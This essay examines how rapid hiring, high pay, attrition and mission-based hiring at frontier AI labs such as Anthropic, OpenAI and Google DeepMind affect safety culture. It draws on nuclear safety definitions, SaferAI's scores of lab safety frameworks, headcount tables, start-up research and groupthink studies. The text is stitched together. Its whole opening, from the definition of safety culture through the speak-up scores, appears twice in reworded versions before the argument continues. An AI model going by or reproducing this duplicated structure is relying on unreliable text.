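# How the size, growth, turnover and pay of frontier AI lab staff affect safety culture

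## Safety culture and the people who staff the frontier labs

Frontier labs, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their staff decide day to day which tests to run on a model before release, which odd results to follow up, and when to tell a manager that a launch should wait. Laws and company policies constrain those decisions, but a policy does little unless someone notices that it applies and is willing to say so. Researchers who study organisations whose failures can kill many people, such as nuclear plants and airlines, call the habits behind such decisions safety culture.

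The labs have hired very fast since 2023 and pay unusually well, and some of their best-known safety researchers have left. People disagree about whether any of this changes how seriously the remaining staff take safety. Answering that requires some idea of what safety culture is, how to measure it, and who works at these companies.

### Where the idea comes from

The term "safety culture" dates from 1986, when the International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert committee that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, used it in a report on that April's Chernobyl disaster. The group defined it in 1991 in a short document known as INSAG-4. By that definition, an organisation has a safety culture when its characteristics and its people's attitudes together ensure that safety issues get the attention their significance warrants, as an "overriding priority".

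INSAG-4 divides safety culture into two parts. Managers have to provide a framework of policies, resources and clear responsibilities, and staff at every level have to respond to it in the right way. For an individual worker, that means asking what could go wrong before starting a task, working carefully, and telling others about anything unexpected.

Chernobyl illustrates why the definition covers the organisation as well as the operators. The advisory group at first mostly blamed the operators, who had broken rules during a test. In 1992 it revised that account and gave more weight to the reactor's design and to failings across the Soviet nuclear industry. Tests at another plant in 1983 had shown that inserting the control rods could, under some conditions, briefly increase the reactor's power. The operators at Chernobyl apparently did not know this, and the finding never changed how their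 control room worked.

Safety culture, as applied to an AI lab, means the shared norms and habits that determine how much weight people give to safety when it competes with other goals. Almost everyone at a lab will favour safety when it doesn't conflict with another goal, so the culture becomes visible only when, for example, a test result threatens a release date or a researcher wants computing power that a product team also wants.

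Norm transmission is the process by which newcomers learn and adopt the working rules of existing staff. They learn some of these rules from onboarding talks and written policies, and many of the others by watching colleagues. A new engineer who sees managers thank a colleague for holding up a release over a strange result learns that such delays are acceptable. If the colleague instead loses the next interesting project, the engineer learns not to hold up releases, whatever the written policy is.

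Staff who think the organisation is getting safety wrong can try to change it by objecting from within, or they can leave, either instead of objecting or afterwards. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses "voice" and "exit" in the 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Voice ranges from commenting on a planning document to casting a formal vote. For example, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to register shares for sale to the public, provides for a special class of stock that gives employees other than the co-founders votes on "certain limited matters". Exit may alert outsiders to a problem, but the organisation also loses the person who saw it.

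Attrition is the share of staff who leave in a year. Companies usually calculate it by dividing the number of leavers by the average headcount, which can be misleading when a company is growing fast. Suppose a lab grows from 1,000 people to 3,000 in a year while 200 people leave. The usual formula gives an attrition rate of 10%, but if all 200 came from the original 1,000, the lab has lost a fifth of the people who knew how it worked before it grew.

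### How to measure a culture

High-hazard industries mostly rely on surveys, incident reports and audits, and each has a known weakness.

Surveys go back at least to 1980, when the psychologist Dov Zohar gave a 40-item questionnaire to workers in 20 Israeli factories. Workers in the same factory tended to agree about how seriously management took safety, and their scores tracked safety inspectors' judgements of the factories. Researchers often call what these surveys measure "safety climate", because they record people's perceptions at one moment rather than deeper habits. Surveys also depend on honest answers, which staff have a reason not to give if their organisation punishes objections.

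In an incident reporting system, people write down errors and near misses. NASA has run one for American aviation since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers report in confidence, NASA removes their names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report promptly. The totals are hard to interpret, because a rise in reports can mean that more is going wrong or that people have become more willing to admit it.

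Auditors interview staff, watch them work and compare what they see with the written rules. Audits are slow and expensive, and the staff know the auditors are there, but this method comes closest to observing behaviour directly.

Most industries can check ideas about staffing and safety culture against their accident records, but AI labs have much less to check against. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, point out that traditional high-risk industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents over decades, whereas some of the harms that worry AI researchers could be irreversible or global the first time they happen. A lab's lack of disasters may reflect an excellent safety culture, or only that its models are not yet capable enough to cause one.

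Little of this kind of evidence about AI labs is public. Outsiders mostly have documents that the companies write about themselves, and even there the companies promise few measurements. Stelling and colleagues assessed 12 companies, and seven of them, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% for involving internal auditors in managing AI risk. Anthropic committed to an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". None of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

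### What twelve companies have put in writing

The December 2025 assessment by Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI is the most detailed public comparison relevant to this subject. After an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, 12 companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. The researchers drew up 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored every company on every criterion and gave a supporting quotation and a reason for each score.

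Overall scores ranged from 8% for the Canadian developer Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies scored low partly because they had not adopted commitments their competitors had already made.

On risk culture, 8 of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%. Its framework includes interviews with engineering teams about early warning signs, regular safety drills, and a commitment to make risk awareness part of the daily work of engineers and product managers. Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI each scored 50% on weaker evidence, which has little to do with whether an engineer would speak up about a dangerous model. Anthropic got credit for "mandatory periodic infosec training" (information security), and xAI for saying it might survey employees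 about important future developments in AI.

A separate criterion gets closer to that. It covers "speak-up culture", roughly whether a company gives its staff a protected way to report problems:

- Anthropic scored 90%. It promised an anonymous channel to the executive responsible for its framework, protection from retaliation, a route to the board for complaints about that executive, and no contract terms that would discourage staff or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.
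- G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, also scored 90%, for clear reporting channels and anonymous reports.
- Microsoft and xAI scored 75%. Microsoft described existing channels with protection from retaliation, and xAI promised protection for whistleblowers, including those who go to government agencies about imminent threats to the public.
- OpenAI scored 25%, since its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy without a commitment against retaliation.

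The paper puts 8 of the 12 companies at 10% or lower here too, but that can't be right if OpenAI got 25%, because then at most seven companies could be that low.

These scores are based on published text, and Stelling and colleagues state that a company's internal practice may be stronger or weaker than its public commitments suggest. For example, one version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions. The next version replaced the names with a reference to an "appropriate governance function", and the score fell, though the councils may have gone on meeting as before. The overall risk governance scores, 12% for Google DeepMind, 49% for Anthropic and 35% for OpenAI, are therefore much better evidence of what an outsider could hold each company to than of how its staff behave.

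Still, I would not dismiss the result entirely.

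## Safety culture and the people who staff the frontier labs

Frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their staff decide, day to day, which tests to run on a model before release, which odd results to follow up, and when to tell a manager that a launch should wait. Laws and company policies constrain those decisions, but a policy has little effect unless someone notices that it applies and is willing to say so. Researchers who study high-hazard organisations (those whose failures can kill many people, such as nuclear plants and airlines) call the habits behind such decisions safety culture.

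The labs have hired very fast since 2023. They also pay unusually well, and some of their best-known safety researchers have left. People disagree about whether any of this changes how seriously the remaining staff take safety. Answering that question requires some idea of what safety culture is, how anyone could measure it, and who works at these companies.

### Where the idea comes from

The term "safety culture" dates from the Chernobyl disaster of April 1986. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, an expert committee that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency, used it in a report on the accident that year and defined it in 1991 in INSAG-4. Under that definition, an organisation has a safety culture when its characteristics and its people's attitudes together ensure that safety issues get, as an "overriding priority", the attention their significance warrants.

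INSAG-4 divides safety culture into two parts. Managers have to provide a framework of policies, resources and clear responsibilities, and staff at every level have to respond to it in the right way. For an individual worker, that means asking what could go wrong before starting a task, working carefully, and telling others about anything unexpected.

Chernobyl illustrates why the definition covers the organisation as well as the people at the controls. The advisory group at first put most of the blame on the operators, who had broken rules during a test. In 1992 it revised its account to give more weight to the reactor's design and to failings across the Soviet nuclear industry. Tests at another plant in 1983 had shown that inserting the control rods could, under some conditions, briefly increase the reactor's power. The operators at Chernobyl apparently did not know this, and it never became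 part of how the control room worked.

In an AI lab, safety culture means the shared norms and habits that determine how much weight people give to safety when it competes with other goals. Almost everyone at a lab will favour safety when it requires no trade-off, so the culture only becomes visible when a test result threatens a release date, or when a safety researcher and a product team want the same computing power.

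Norm transmission is how new staff learn and adopt the working rules of those already there. They learn some of these rules from onboarding talks and written policies, and much of the rest by watching colleagues. A new engineer who sees managers thank a colleague for holding up a release over a strange result learns that such delays are welcome. If the colleague instead loses the next interesting project, the engineer learns not to do the same, whatever the written policy is.

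Staff who think their organisation is getting safety wrong can try to change it by objecting from within, or they can leave, whether or not they have objected first. The economist Albert Hirschman called these responses "voice" and "exit" in his 1970 book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*. Voice can be as small as a comment on a planning document or as formal as a vote. For example, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed to register shares for sale to the public, provides for a special class of stock for employees other than the co-founders, with votes on "certain limited matters". Exit may alert outsiders to a problem, but the organisation also loses the person who saw it.

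Attrition is the share of staff who leave in a year. Companies usually calculate it by dividing the number of leavers by the average headcount, which can hide the loss of experienced staff in a fast-growing company. Suppose a lab grows from 1,000 people to 3,000 in a year while 200 people leave. The usual formula gives an attrition rate of 10%, but if all 200 came from the original 1,000, the lab has lost a fifth of the people who knew how it used to work.

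### How to measure a culture

High-hazard industries mostly rely on surveys, incident reports and audits, and each has a known weakness.

Surveys of safety culture go back at least to 1980, when the psychologist Dov Zohar published results from a 40-item questionnaire for workers in 20 Israeli factories. Workers in the same factory tended to agree about how seriously management took safety, and their scores correlated with safety inspectors' judgements of the factories. Researchers often say such surveys measure "safety climate", because they record what people perceive at one moment and may miss deeper habits. Surveys also depend on honest answers, which staff have a reason not to give if their organisation punishes objections.

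In an incident reporting system, people write down errors and near misses. NASA has run one for American aviation since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers report in confidence, NASA removes their names, and the regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that are reported promptly. The totals are hard to interpret because a rise in reports can mean that more is going wrong or that people have become more willing to admit it.

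Auditors interview staff, watch them work and compare what they see with the written rules. This method comes closest to observing behaviour directly, although it is slow and expensive, and the staff know the auditors are there.

AI labs have far fewer accidents to check their safety culture against than most industries do. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that traditional high-risk industries developed their safety practices by learning from accidents, whereas some of the harms that worry AI researchers could be irreversible or global the first time they happen. A lab may have avoided disaster because its safety culture is excellent, or because its models are not yet capable enough to cause one.

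Little of this kind of evidence about AI labs is public. Outsiders rely mostly on documents that the companies write about themselves, in which the companies promise few measurements. Seven of the 12 companies that Stelling and colleagues assessed, including OpenAI and Meta, scored 0% for involving internal auditors in managing AI risk. Anthropic committed to an outside review about once a year, but limited it to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". None of the 12 promised to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference.

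### What twelve companies have put in writing

After an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024, 12 companies published safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and limiting catastrophic risks from their models. In an assessment from December 2025, Stelling and colleagues at the organisation SaferAI scored each company on 65 weighted criteria, which they based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave their reasoning for every score.

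Overall scores ranged from 8% for the Canadian developer Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing commitment on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies scored low partly because they had not adopted commitments their competitors had already made.

On risk culture, 8 of the 12 companies scored 10% or lower. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored highest, at 75%. Its framework includes interviews with engineering teams about early warning signs, regular safety drills, and a commitment to make risk awareness part of the daily work of engineers and product managers. Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI each got 50% for weaker commitments that have little to do with whether an engineer would speak up about a dangerous model. Anthropic's credit came from "mandatory periodic infosec training", which covers information security, and xAI's came from a statement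 that it might survey employees about important future developments in AI.

A separate criterion gets closer to that. It covers "speak-up culture", roughly whether a company gives its staff a protected way to report problems:

- Anthropic scored 90%. It promised an anonymous channel to the executive responsible for its framework, protection from retaliation, a route to the board for complaints about that executive, and no non-disparagement terms (contract clauses against criticising the company) that could discourage staff or former staff from raising safety concerns in public.
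- G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, also scored 90%, for clear reporting channels and anonymous reports.
- Microsoft and xAI scored 75%. Microsoft described existing channels with protection from retaliation, and xAI promised protection for whistleblowers, including those who go to government agencies about imminent threats to the public.
- OpenAI scored 25%, since its framework mentioned a whistleblower policy without a commitment against retaliation.

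The paper also says 8 of the 12 companies got 10% or lower here, but if OpenAI got 25%, at most seven could have.

These scores are based on published text, and Stelling and colleagues state that a company with few public commitments may have stronger internal practice than its document suggests, or the reverse. For example, one version of Google DeepMind's framework named three internal councils with a role in safety decisions. The next version replaced the names with a reference to an "appropriate governance function", and the score fell, though the councils may have kept meeting as before. For risk governance as a whole, Google DeepMind got 12%, against 49% for Anthropic and 35% for OpenAI. These scores are better evidence of what an outsider could hold each company to than of how its staff behave.

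Promising a protected reporting channel is much easier than running one well. Most of the companies did not even promise one, which is mild evidence that they were not thinking about the subject when they drafted.

### How many people work there

Anthropic's headcount is now easier to establish than its culture. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026) cites the company's share filing, which reports growth from roughly 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026. Fried (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus*, also puts revenue per employee above $6.6 million. Because both reports rely on the same filing, their agreement makes a misreading less likely but doesn't independently confirm the figures. The filing deserves more trust than most sources because a company faces legal liability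 for false statements in it.

The other figures are weaker. The technology publication The Information reported the 2023 numbers for OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI's March 2026 figure comes from *OpenAI plans to almost double its headcount this year, FT says* (Tetley, 2026), which relayed a Financial Times story that relied on two unnamed people. OpenAI did not immediately respond to a request for comment. The only count here that covers all three labs on one day is Andrew Trask's tally from LinkedIn, which the blogger thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

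| Date | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 375 (February) | 85 (January) | – | The Information |
| Late 2023 | 770 | 300 | – | The Information |
| End of 2024 | – | about 940 | – | EconoTimes, from the share filing |
| March 2026 | about 4,500 | – | – | Tetley, from the Financial Times |
| 28 July 2026 | 10,473 | 5,567 | 10,219 | LinkedIn, in thezvi |
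| 30 September 2026 | – | about 5,300 | – | EconoTimes, from the share filing |
| End of 2026 (plan) | about 8,000 | – | – | Tetley, from the Financial Times |

A dash marks a date for which these sources give no figure.

Anthropic's staff roughly tripled in 2023, tripled again in 2024, and then grew 5.6 times in the 21 months from the start of 2025 to September 2026. The company added about 215 people over most of 2023, and on average about that many every month during those 21 months.

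The table shows OpenAI with about 4,500 people in March and more than 10,000 on LinkedIn in July. Growth explains only part of the gap. If OpenAI had hired at an even pace towards its target of 8,000, it would have had around 6,100 people by late July, and LinkedIn's number is about 70% higher than that.

LinkedIn counts anyone who names a company as their employer, so its count can include contractors, interns, former employees who never updated their profiles, and people who never worked there at all. It also misses staff without a profile. If Anthropic was adding about 200 people a month, it had about 4,900 employees in late July, which would mean LinkedIn overstated its headcount by roughly 14%. If LinkedIn overstated OpenAI's headcount by the same percentage, OpenAI would have over 9,000 people, well above what the March plan implied.

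So either LinkedIn is much less accurate for OpenAI than for Anthropic, OpenAI hired far faster than planned, or the March figure left out some groups of workers. The LinkedIn explanation seems plausible for a company as famous as OpenAI, but these sources aren't enough to confirm it. Until OpenAI publishes a count, the safest estimate is that it had between 6,000 and 10,000 people in mid-2026.

Google DeepMind's headcount is even harder to determine. Its parent company, Alphabet, reports headcount for the whole group, and it is not entirely clear which Google employees the tally includes under its label "Google / DeepMind". A single LinkedIn figure is also not enough to estimate how fast the lab has grown.

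The uncertainty about headcount matters because many other figures are calculated as a share of it. For instance, the 350 OpenAI signatures on an open letter of July 2026 come to 3.3% of staff by LinkedIn's count and 7.8% by the March count. Any outside estimate of OpenAI's attrition rate has the same problem.

### Who the staff are

A lab where most staff train models differs from one of the same size where most sell subscriptions. The best public evidence on the mix of staff comes from job advertisements. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) reviewed the leading labs' open roles in early March 2026 for the research group Epoch AI. Sales and related work was the largest category at both Anthropic and OpenAI. It made up 31% of openings at Anthropic, up from 17% a year earlier, and 28% at OpenAI, up from 18%. Research made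 up 12% at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

Much of the growth came from technical jobs that help customers use AI. Over the year, these rose from 5% to 11% of openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Nearly half of the sales openings were outside the United States, mostly in Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. Google DeepMind's job advertisements are of little use here, because Google's existing sales organisation distributes its models.

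Job listings show whom a company wants to hire, and its current staff may be quite different. One listing can also lead to ten hires or to none. OpenAI's 21 chip-related openings were 3% of its total, which implies about 700 listings, but it reportedly planned to add some 3,500 people by the end of the year. Either many listings stood for several jobs, or the company had yet to advertise most of the jobs. Even so, researchers were a small minority of the people these two labs were trying to recruit, and a growing share of newcomers will have little direct contact with the training and testing of models.

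A salesperson in Tokyo who has never read the company's safety framework may do no harm if the few hundred people who test and release models take it seriously. But sales staff also bring customers' demands and deadlines into the company, and these compete with safety.

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), a study that Anthropic published about its own workforce, found that junior positions made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring than before. Hiring managers increasingly emphasised autonomy and judgement over technical expertise in a particular field. Experienced recruits may be readier to challenge a bad decision, but they also bring working habits from previous employers, and the lab has more to undo if those habits are poor.

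The same study gives a reason to doubt headcount as a measure of a lab's size. By August 2026, AI agents at Anthropic did six hours of interactive work for every hour that employees worked. Even non-technical employees would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. Safety culture depends on people noticing problems, and at Anthropic the amount of work to check has grown faster than the number of people. Employees have responded by building tools to monitor the agents, which help to the extent that they flag the right problems.

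There is little data on how long employees have been at the company. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026) reported an estimate by the investor Paul Kedrosky that the median Anthropic employee had been there for roughly nine months. Kedrosky inferred this from the company's age and growth, without access to personnel records. The estimate is believable given the headcounts above, but it covers the whole company. The median safety researcher or manager could easily have been there much longer, and these are the people who matter most for passing on norms.

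None of these sources gives the share of staff who work on safety, which would be the most useful number. Denain and Hutcheson's published breakdown has no figure for safety roles, and the reported totals from Anthropic's filing do not list them separately. Any such figure would also depend on who counts as safety staff, and a company that wants to look careful can use a broad definition. Safety staff are employees whose main job is to study, test for or reduce the risks of the models. That includes someone who looks for signs of deception in a model, but it is less clear whether it includes an engineer who trains a chatbot to refuse dangerous requests or a security specialist who protects the model from theft.

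The headcount sources have no data on age or previous careers either. Researchers could estimate both from LinkedIn profiles, with the same errors that affect the totals. The US government publishes approved petitions by employer for the H-1B, the main temporary visa for skilled workers. Those records count approvals, including renewals, so they do not give the share of current staff who hold the visa. That share matters because an H-1B worker who loses a job generally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country, and so has more to lose from a dispute with a manager than a citizen does.

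## The view that selection and shared mission keep a growing lab safe

If the median Anthropic employee has been there for about nine months, most of the people who have to uphold the company's safety norms had no part in creating them. Some lab leaders think a lab can grow several times over and keep its norms if it hires people who already share them, continues to teach those norms, and gives staff a stake in the mission.

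On this view, a lab depends on its engineers' judgment when no rule applies, because nobody can write a rule for every odd result that a new model might produce. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that AI's risks "depend heavily on the choices made by the people who build it", as well as on the societies that govern it. If that is right, hiring is a safety measure. Growth may even help, because a famous lab with many applicants can turn down skilled engineers who don't care about safety.

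### How Anthropic hires for its mission

Most of the public detail concerns Anthropic. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, for the news site Axios, that all Anthropic candidates go through a culture interview. One applicant recalled being asked how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. Others remembered a milder question about safety trade-offs that could reduce revenue. Interviewers also ask candidates about a moral quandary they have faced.

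The Chinese business site Huxiu's *Anthropic面试禁止使用AI，独特文化面试考察价值观* (2026) adds that the culture interviewer can veto someone who passed every technical round, and that candidates score much better if they challenge the company with good reasons. Huxiu is a weaker source than Axios, but the second detail is important if true, because it would mean Anthropic selects for disagreement as well as belief.

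Amodei does much of the teaching himself. In *Anthropic's Dario Amodei is steering a possible $2 trillion IPO*, Quiroz-Gutierrez quotes him as saying he spends "a third, maybe 40%" of his time on the company's culture. Every two weeks he talks to the staff for an hour from a three- or four-page document, and between talks he answers questions on the company's internal chat.

Employees also have some formal power. Anthropic's seven co-founders hold 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, while a trust elects most of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's share filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule that trust. If he is right, the company's culture interviews also help determine who has a vote on its future.

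Amodei hopes that the effect will spread to other labs. Fore (2026), in *Anthropic CEO asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, reports that he asks new hires to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over. Amodei says that after five such messages, the rival gets sick of it and sets up a team to do what Anthropic does. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls this kind of competition over safety a "race to the top".

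Nearly all of this comes from Amodei or from people close to the hiring process, and none of it measures whether the screen works. Anyone can look up the share-price question online, and some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching. A person who wants the job for the money has an incentive to say they would be fine with the stock becoming worthless. One anonymous poster whom Mills quotes told the interviewer they wouldn't be, and thought the interviewer disliked the answer. The screen could therefore reject honest candidates in favor of well-prepared ones.

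Amodei seems to have doubts too. In February 2026 he said that everyone at Anthropic "has faith that everyone else there is working for the right reason". By August, according to Mills's unnamed source, he was questioning whether newer employees were joining for the right reasons.

Huxiu reports that Anthropic has a two-year retention rate of 80%, the highest among its competitors, and that engineers are eight times as likely to move from OpenAI to Anthropic as the other way. Belief in the mission could explain these figures, but so could staff holding shares that were rising fast in value.

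### Should safety-minded people take these jobs?

People who worry about AI catastrophes have argued for years over whether to work at the companies that might cause one. Those in favour point out that the labs have the strongest models and the most computing power, so some safety research is possible only there. Safety jobs are also hard to fill. If careful people refuse them, the lab will hire someone less careful or leave the post empty, and fewer of the staff will take a worrying result seriously.

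But most jobs at a lab speed up the development of more powerful models, whatever the employee's motives. A new hire may also come to worry less about the risks because colleagues don't seem worried, or because worrying could cost them money. So the case for joining depends partly on whether new hires influence their colleagues or are influenced by them. A cautious engineer could hope to shape Anthropic's habits when it had 85 people, in January 2023, but one among 5,300 mostly can't, unless the lab keeps hiring many others like them.

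### Start-ups that kept their founding model

The best evidence that founding norms can last comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which began following young Silicon Valley technology firms in 1994. Most of the firms were no more than ten years old, and they had at least ten employees. They worked in fields such as computing, telecommunications, semiconductors and medical technology.

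The researchers asked founders what organisational model they had in mind when they started, and asked current chief executives what model they had in mind now. *Labor Pains* (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001) sorted the answers by what would keep employees at the firm, how the firm would choose them, and how it would coordinate their work. Five combinations stood out. The last column of the table below shows how many founders had each model among the 156 firms in a later paper, where 70 founders fitted none of the five.

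| Model | What keeps people | Hired for | Coordinated by | Founders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | Skills | Peers and culture | 49 |
| Star | Interesting work | Long-term potential | Professional standards | 13 |
| Commitment | Belonging ("love") | Cultural fit | Peers and culture | 11 |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | Skills | Formal procedures | 8 |
| Autocracy | Money | Skills | The boss, directly | 5 |

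The later paper, *Organizational identities and the hazard of change* (Hannan, Baron and colleagues, 2006), followed 154 of the firms until June 2001, and 28 of them failed. The risk of failure was about three times as high where the chief executive's model differed from the founder's, after adjusting for factors such as industry and revenue. Bringing in an outsider as chief executive made no appreciable difference.

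None of the 11 commitment firms failed. This is the project's most quoted result, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds. Only 18% of all the firms failed, so a random group of 11 would have had no failures about one time in ten. The finding about changing models is based on far more firms.

Changing the model also increased turnover. Baron and colleagues, who had turnover data for about 100 firms, say that a firm that changed on all three dimensions would have annual turnover about 4 percentage points higher than one that hadn't changed. This looks like an arithmetic slip. Their equation predicts the square root of turnover, and they squared the change alone instead of adding it to the baseline first. Adding the baseline before squaring gives annual turnover of about 21% for the firm that changed and 7% for the one that didn't.

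The people who left seem to have been mostly long-serving staff, who at a lab are the people newcomers learn from. Firms that had changed their model had fewer employees with five or more years' service, even after the researchers accounted for recent turnover.

In an interview with Rigoglioso (2007) for Stanford's business school, Hannan said that bureaucratic and autocratic models work better in large companies, but that switching to them from a star or commitment model is dangerous. The 2006 paper didn't test the claim about size. Still, no commitment firm in the sample had become a bureaucracy, so either the founders' norms were hard to replace or these firms never grew enough to need one.

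I would be careful about applying any of this to AI labs. The project measured whether firms survived, and a lab can succeed as a business while taking terrible risks. The researchers also relied on founders' memories and couldn't date the changes. Baron and colleagues call their results "suggestive, not definitive". The firms were also small. In the turnover data, the median was about 40 employees and the largest firm had roughly 1,700, less than a third of Anthropic's current size.

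Anthropic most resembles a commitment firm, since it hires for fit and relies heavily on shared beliefs. But employees of a commitment firm are attached to the company, whereas Anthropic asks for attachment to a purpose. This may be good for safety, because someone loyal to a purpose has a reason to object when the company departs from it. Baron and colleagues also found a few founders who combined attachment to the company and hiring for fit with direct control by the boss, which they called an "autocratic cult variant". A critic of Amodei's influence might put Anthropic in that group, but Amodei says he can no longer weigh in on every technical and product decision.

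The other two labs are harder to place. Google DeepMind began with many academic researchers, which suggests a star model, but it is now part of a very large bureaucracy. OpenAI also first recruited well-known researchers, but much of its recent hiring is for sales and customer support roles with defined tasks, which is closer to the engineering or bureaucracy model. If these guesses are right, both labs have already gone through the kind of change that the Stanford project found most disruptive.

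### What high-reliability organisations do

A high-reliability organisation does hazardous work with far fewer serious accidents than one would expect from its technology. In the 1980s Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin at the University of California, Berkeley, began studying three examples: air traffic control, an electricity company with a nuclear plant, and US Navy aircraft carriers. The psychologist Karl Weick later worked with Roberts and developed much of the theory.

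They found that these organisations train all the time, including on carriers, where new sailors constantly replace experienced ones. The organisations also let expertise override rank when things get busy. Even the most junior sailor on a carrier's flight deck has the authority and the duty to stop flight operations on seeing a danger.

People in these organisations pay close attention to small failures. They treat a near miss as a sign that something is wrong with the system, while others might take it as proof that the safeguards work. Weick and colleagues retell the story of a sailor on the carrier *Carl Vinson* who reported losing a tool on the deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. The ship sent its airborne planes to bases on land until the crew found the tool, and the next day the sailor received a formal commendation.

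Weick argued in 1987 that a strong culture can partly replace central control. Once people have learned the same assumptions, managers can let them make decisions on the spot and still expect the decisions to fit together. Amodei hopes for something similar from his fortnightly talks.

The research supports training much more than selection. The Navy takes large numbers of very young people, without a culture interview, and drills them until stopping a landing is routine. A lab that followed this example would let junior engineers pause a training run, have them practise doing so, and thank people for false alarms, with culture interviews playing a small part at most.

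The lessons also may not transfer to AI labs. The researchers picked organisations with good records and had no matched group with bad ones, so they couldn't show that these habits made the organisations safe. (Proponents of normal accident theory doubt that any culture can make some technologies safe.) A flight deck crew also repeats well-understood tasks many times a day and sees most mistakes at once, whereas staff at an AI lab work with systems that nobody fully understands, and a flaw in a model's training may not show for months.

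### Does hiring for agreement create blind spots?

The main objection is that people who agree about the mission may also miss the same things. In 1987 the psychologist Benjamin Schneider proposed the attraction-selection-attrition model, which describes how this can happen. People apply to organisations that seem to suit them, organisations choose applicants who fit, and those who turn out not to fit leave. The staff become more alike over time even if nobody intends it, and Schneider warned that such an organisation may fail to notice when the world around it changes. In 1998 he and colleagues compared personality tests from about 13,000 managers at 142 organisations and found that managers in the same organisation tended to have similar personalities.

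Anthropic's staff are most likely to leave unexamined the belief that a careful company should build frontier AI. People who think nobody should build it mostly don't apply, and people who think the dangers are overblown may not pass the interview. The people it hires could argue fiercely about how to test the next model without seriously asking whether to train it.

In his 1972 work on groupthink, Irving Janis argued that President Kennedy's advisers approved the disastrous 1961 invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs because they valued unity too highly. They kept their doubts to themselves, took silence for agreement, and assumed that a group of such good people would not do something wrong. That last assumption is an obvious danger for a company whose staff believe they are protecting humanity. Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI*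 (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report, says that Amodei's essays, memos and talks have established "a constellation of beliefs" at Anthropic.

Experimental support for the theory of groupthink is mixed. In a 1977 study by Matie Flowers, teams whose leader pushed a favoured answer early proposed fewer solutions, but close-knit teams did no worse than others. If the same holds for labs, a chief executive who gives their view first is a bigger problem than a shared mission.

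Defenders of mission hiring reply that staff can agree about ends and still argue about means. Janis's own cases support them. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Kennedy relied on many of the same advisers as he had for the Bay of Pigs invasion the year before. They were no less united in their aims, but he got much better decisions from them after changing the procedure. He stayed away from some meetings, brought in outside experts, and told two close aides to attack every proposal.

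One way to test whether Anthropic's staff can do the same is to look at serious mistakes that later came to light and check whether any employee had raised the problem beforehand. If outsiders keep finding flaws that no employee had noticed, the staff probably share blind spots. If employees had noticed but managers overruled them, selection worked and the problem has another cause. Anthropic could also check whether people who did well in the culture interview later report more problems than those who barely passed.

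In early 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training its AI beyond a certain level of capability unless it could guarantee adequate safety measures. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company blamed competitive pressure and a lack of regulation. The decision shows that hiring people who share a mission doesn't guarantee that a safety commitment will last. But only the company's internal records would show whether the decision followed months of real argument or almost none.

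## The view that growth, money and departures erode safety norms

Hiring people who share a mission protects a lab's safety culture only while those people stay and win some of their arguments. Critics of the labs, including several former employees, think commercial growth makes both less likely.

A lab needs billions of dollars to train frontier models, and the investors who supply the money expect revenue. Interconnects' *AI Safety Culture Confronts Capitalism* (2024) argues that an independent lab can raise enough only by looking normal to traditional investors. On this view, the lab's handling of safety then drifts towards that of any big technology company, even if nobody at the lab has changed their mind about safety.

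As a lab grows, hiring can change its staff's attitudes to safety. To earn revenue, the lab needs products, launch dates and salespeople, and its success attracts applicants who would have ignored a small research lab. Suppose the safety researchers then start losing disputes over computing power or testing time, and some of them leave. An engineer who arrives the next month never meets them, sees launches go ahead on schedule, and concludes that this is how the lab works. If this keeps happening, the lab may still publish a safety policy that hardly anyone there has seen a colleague act on.

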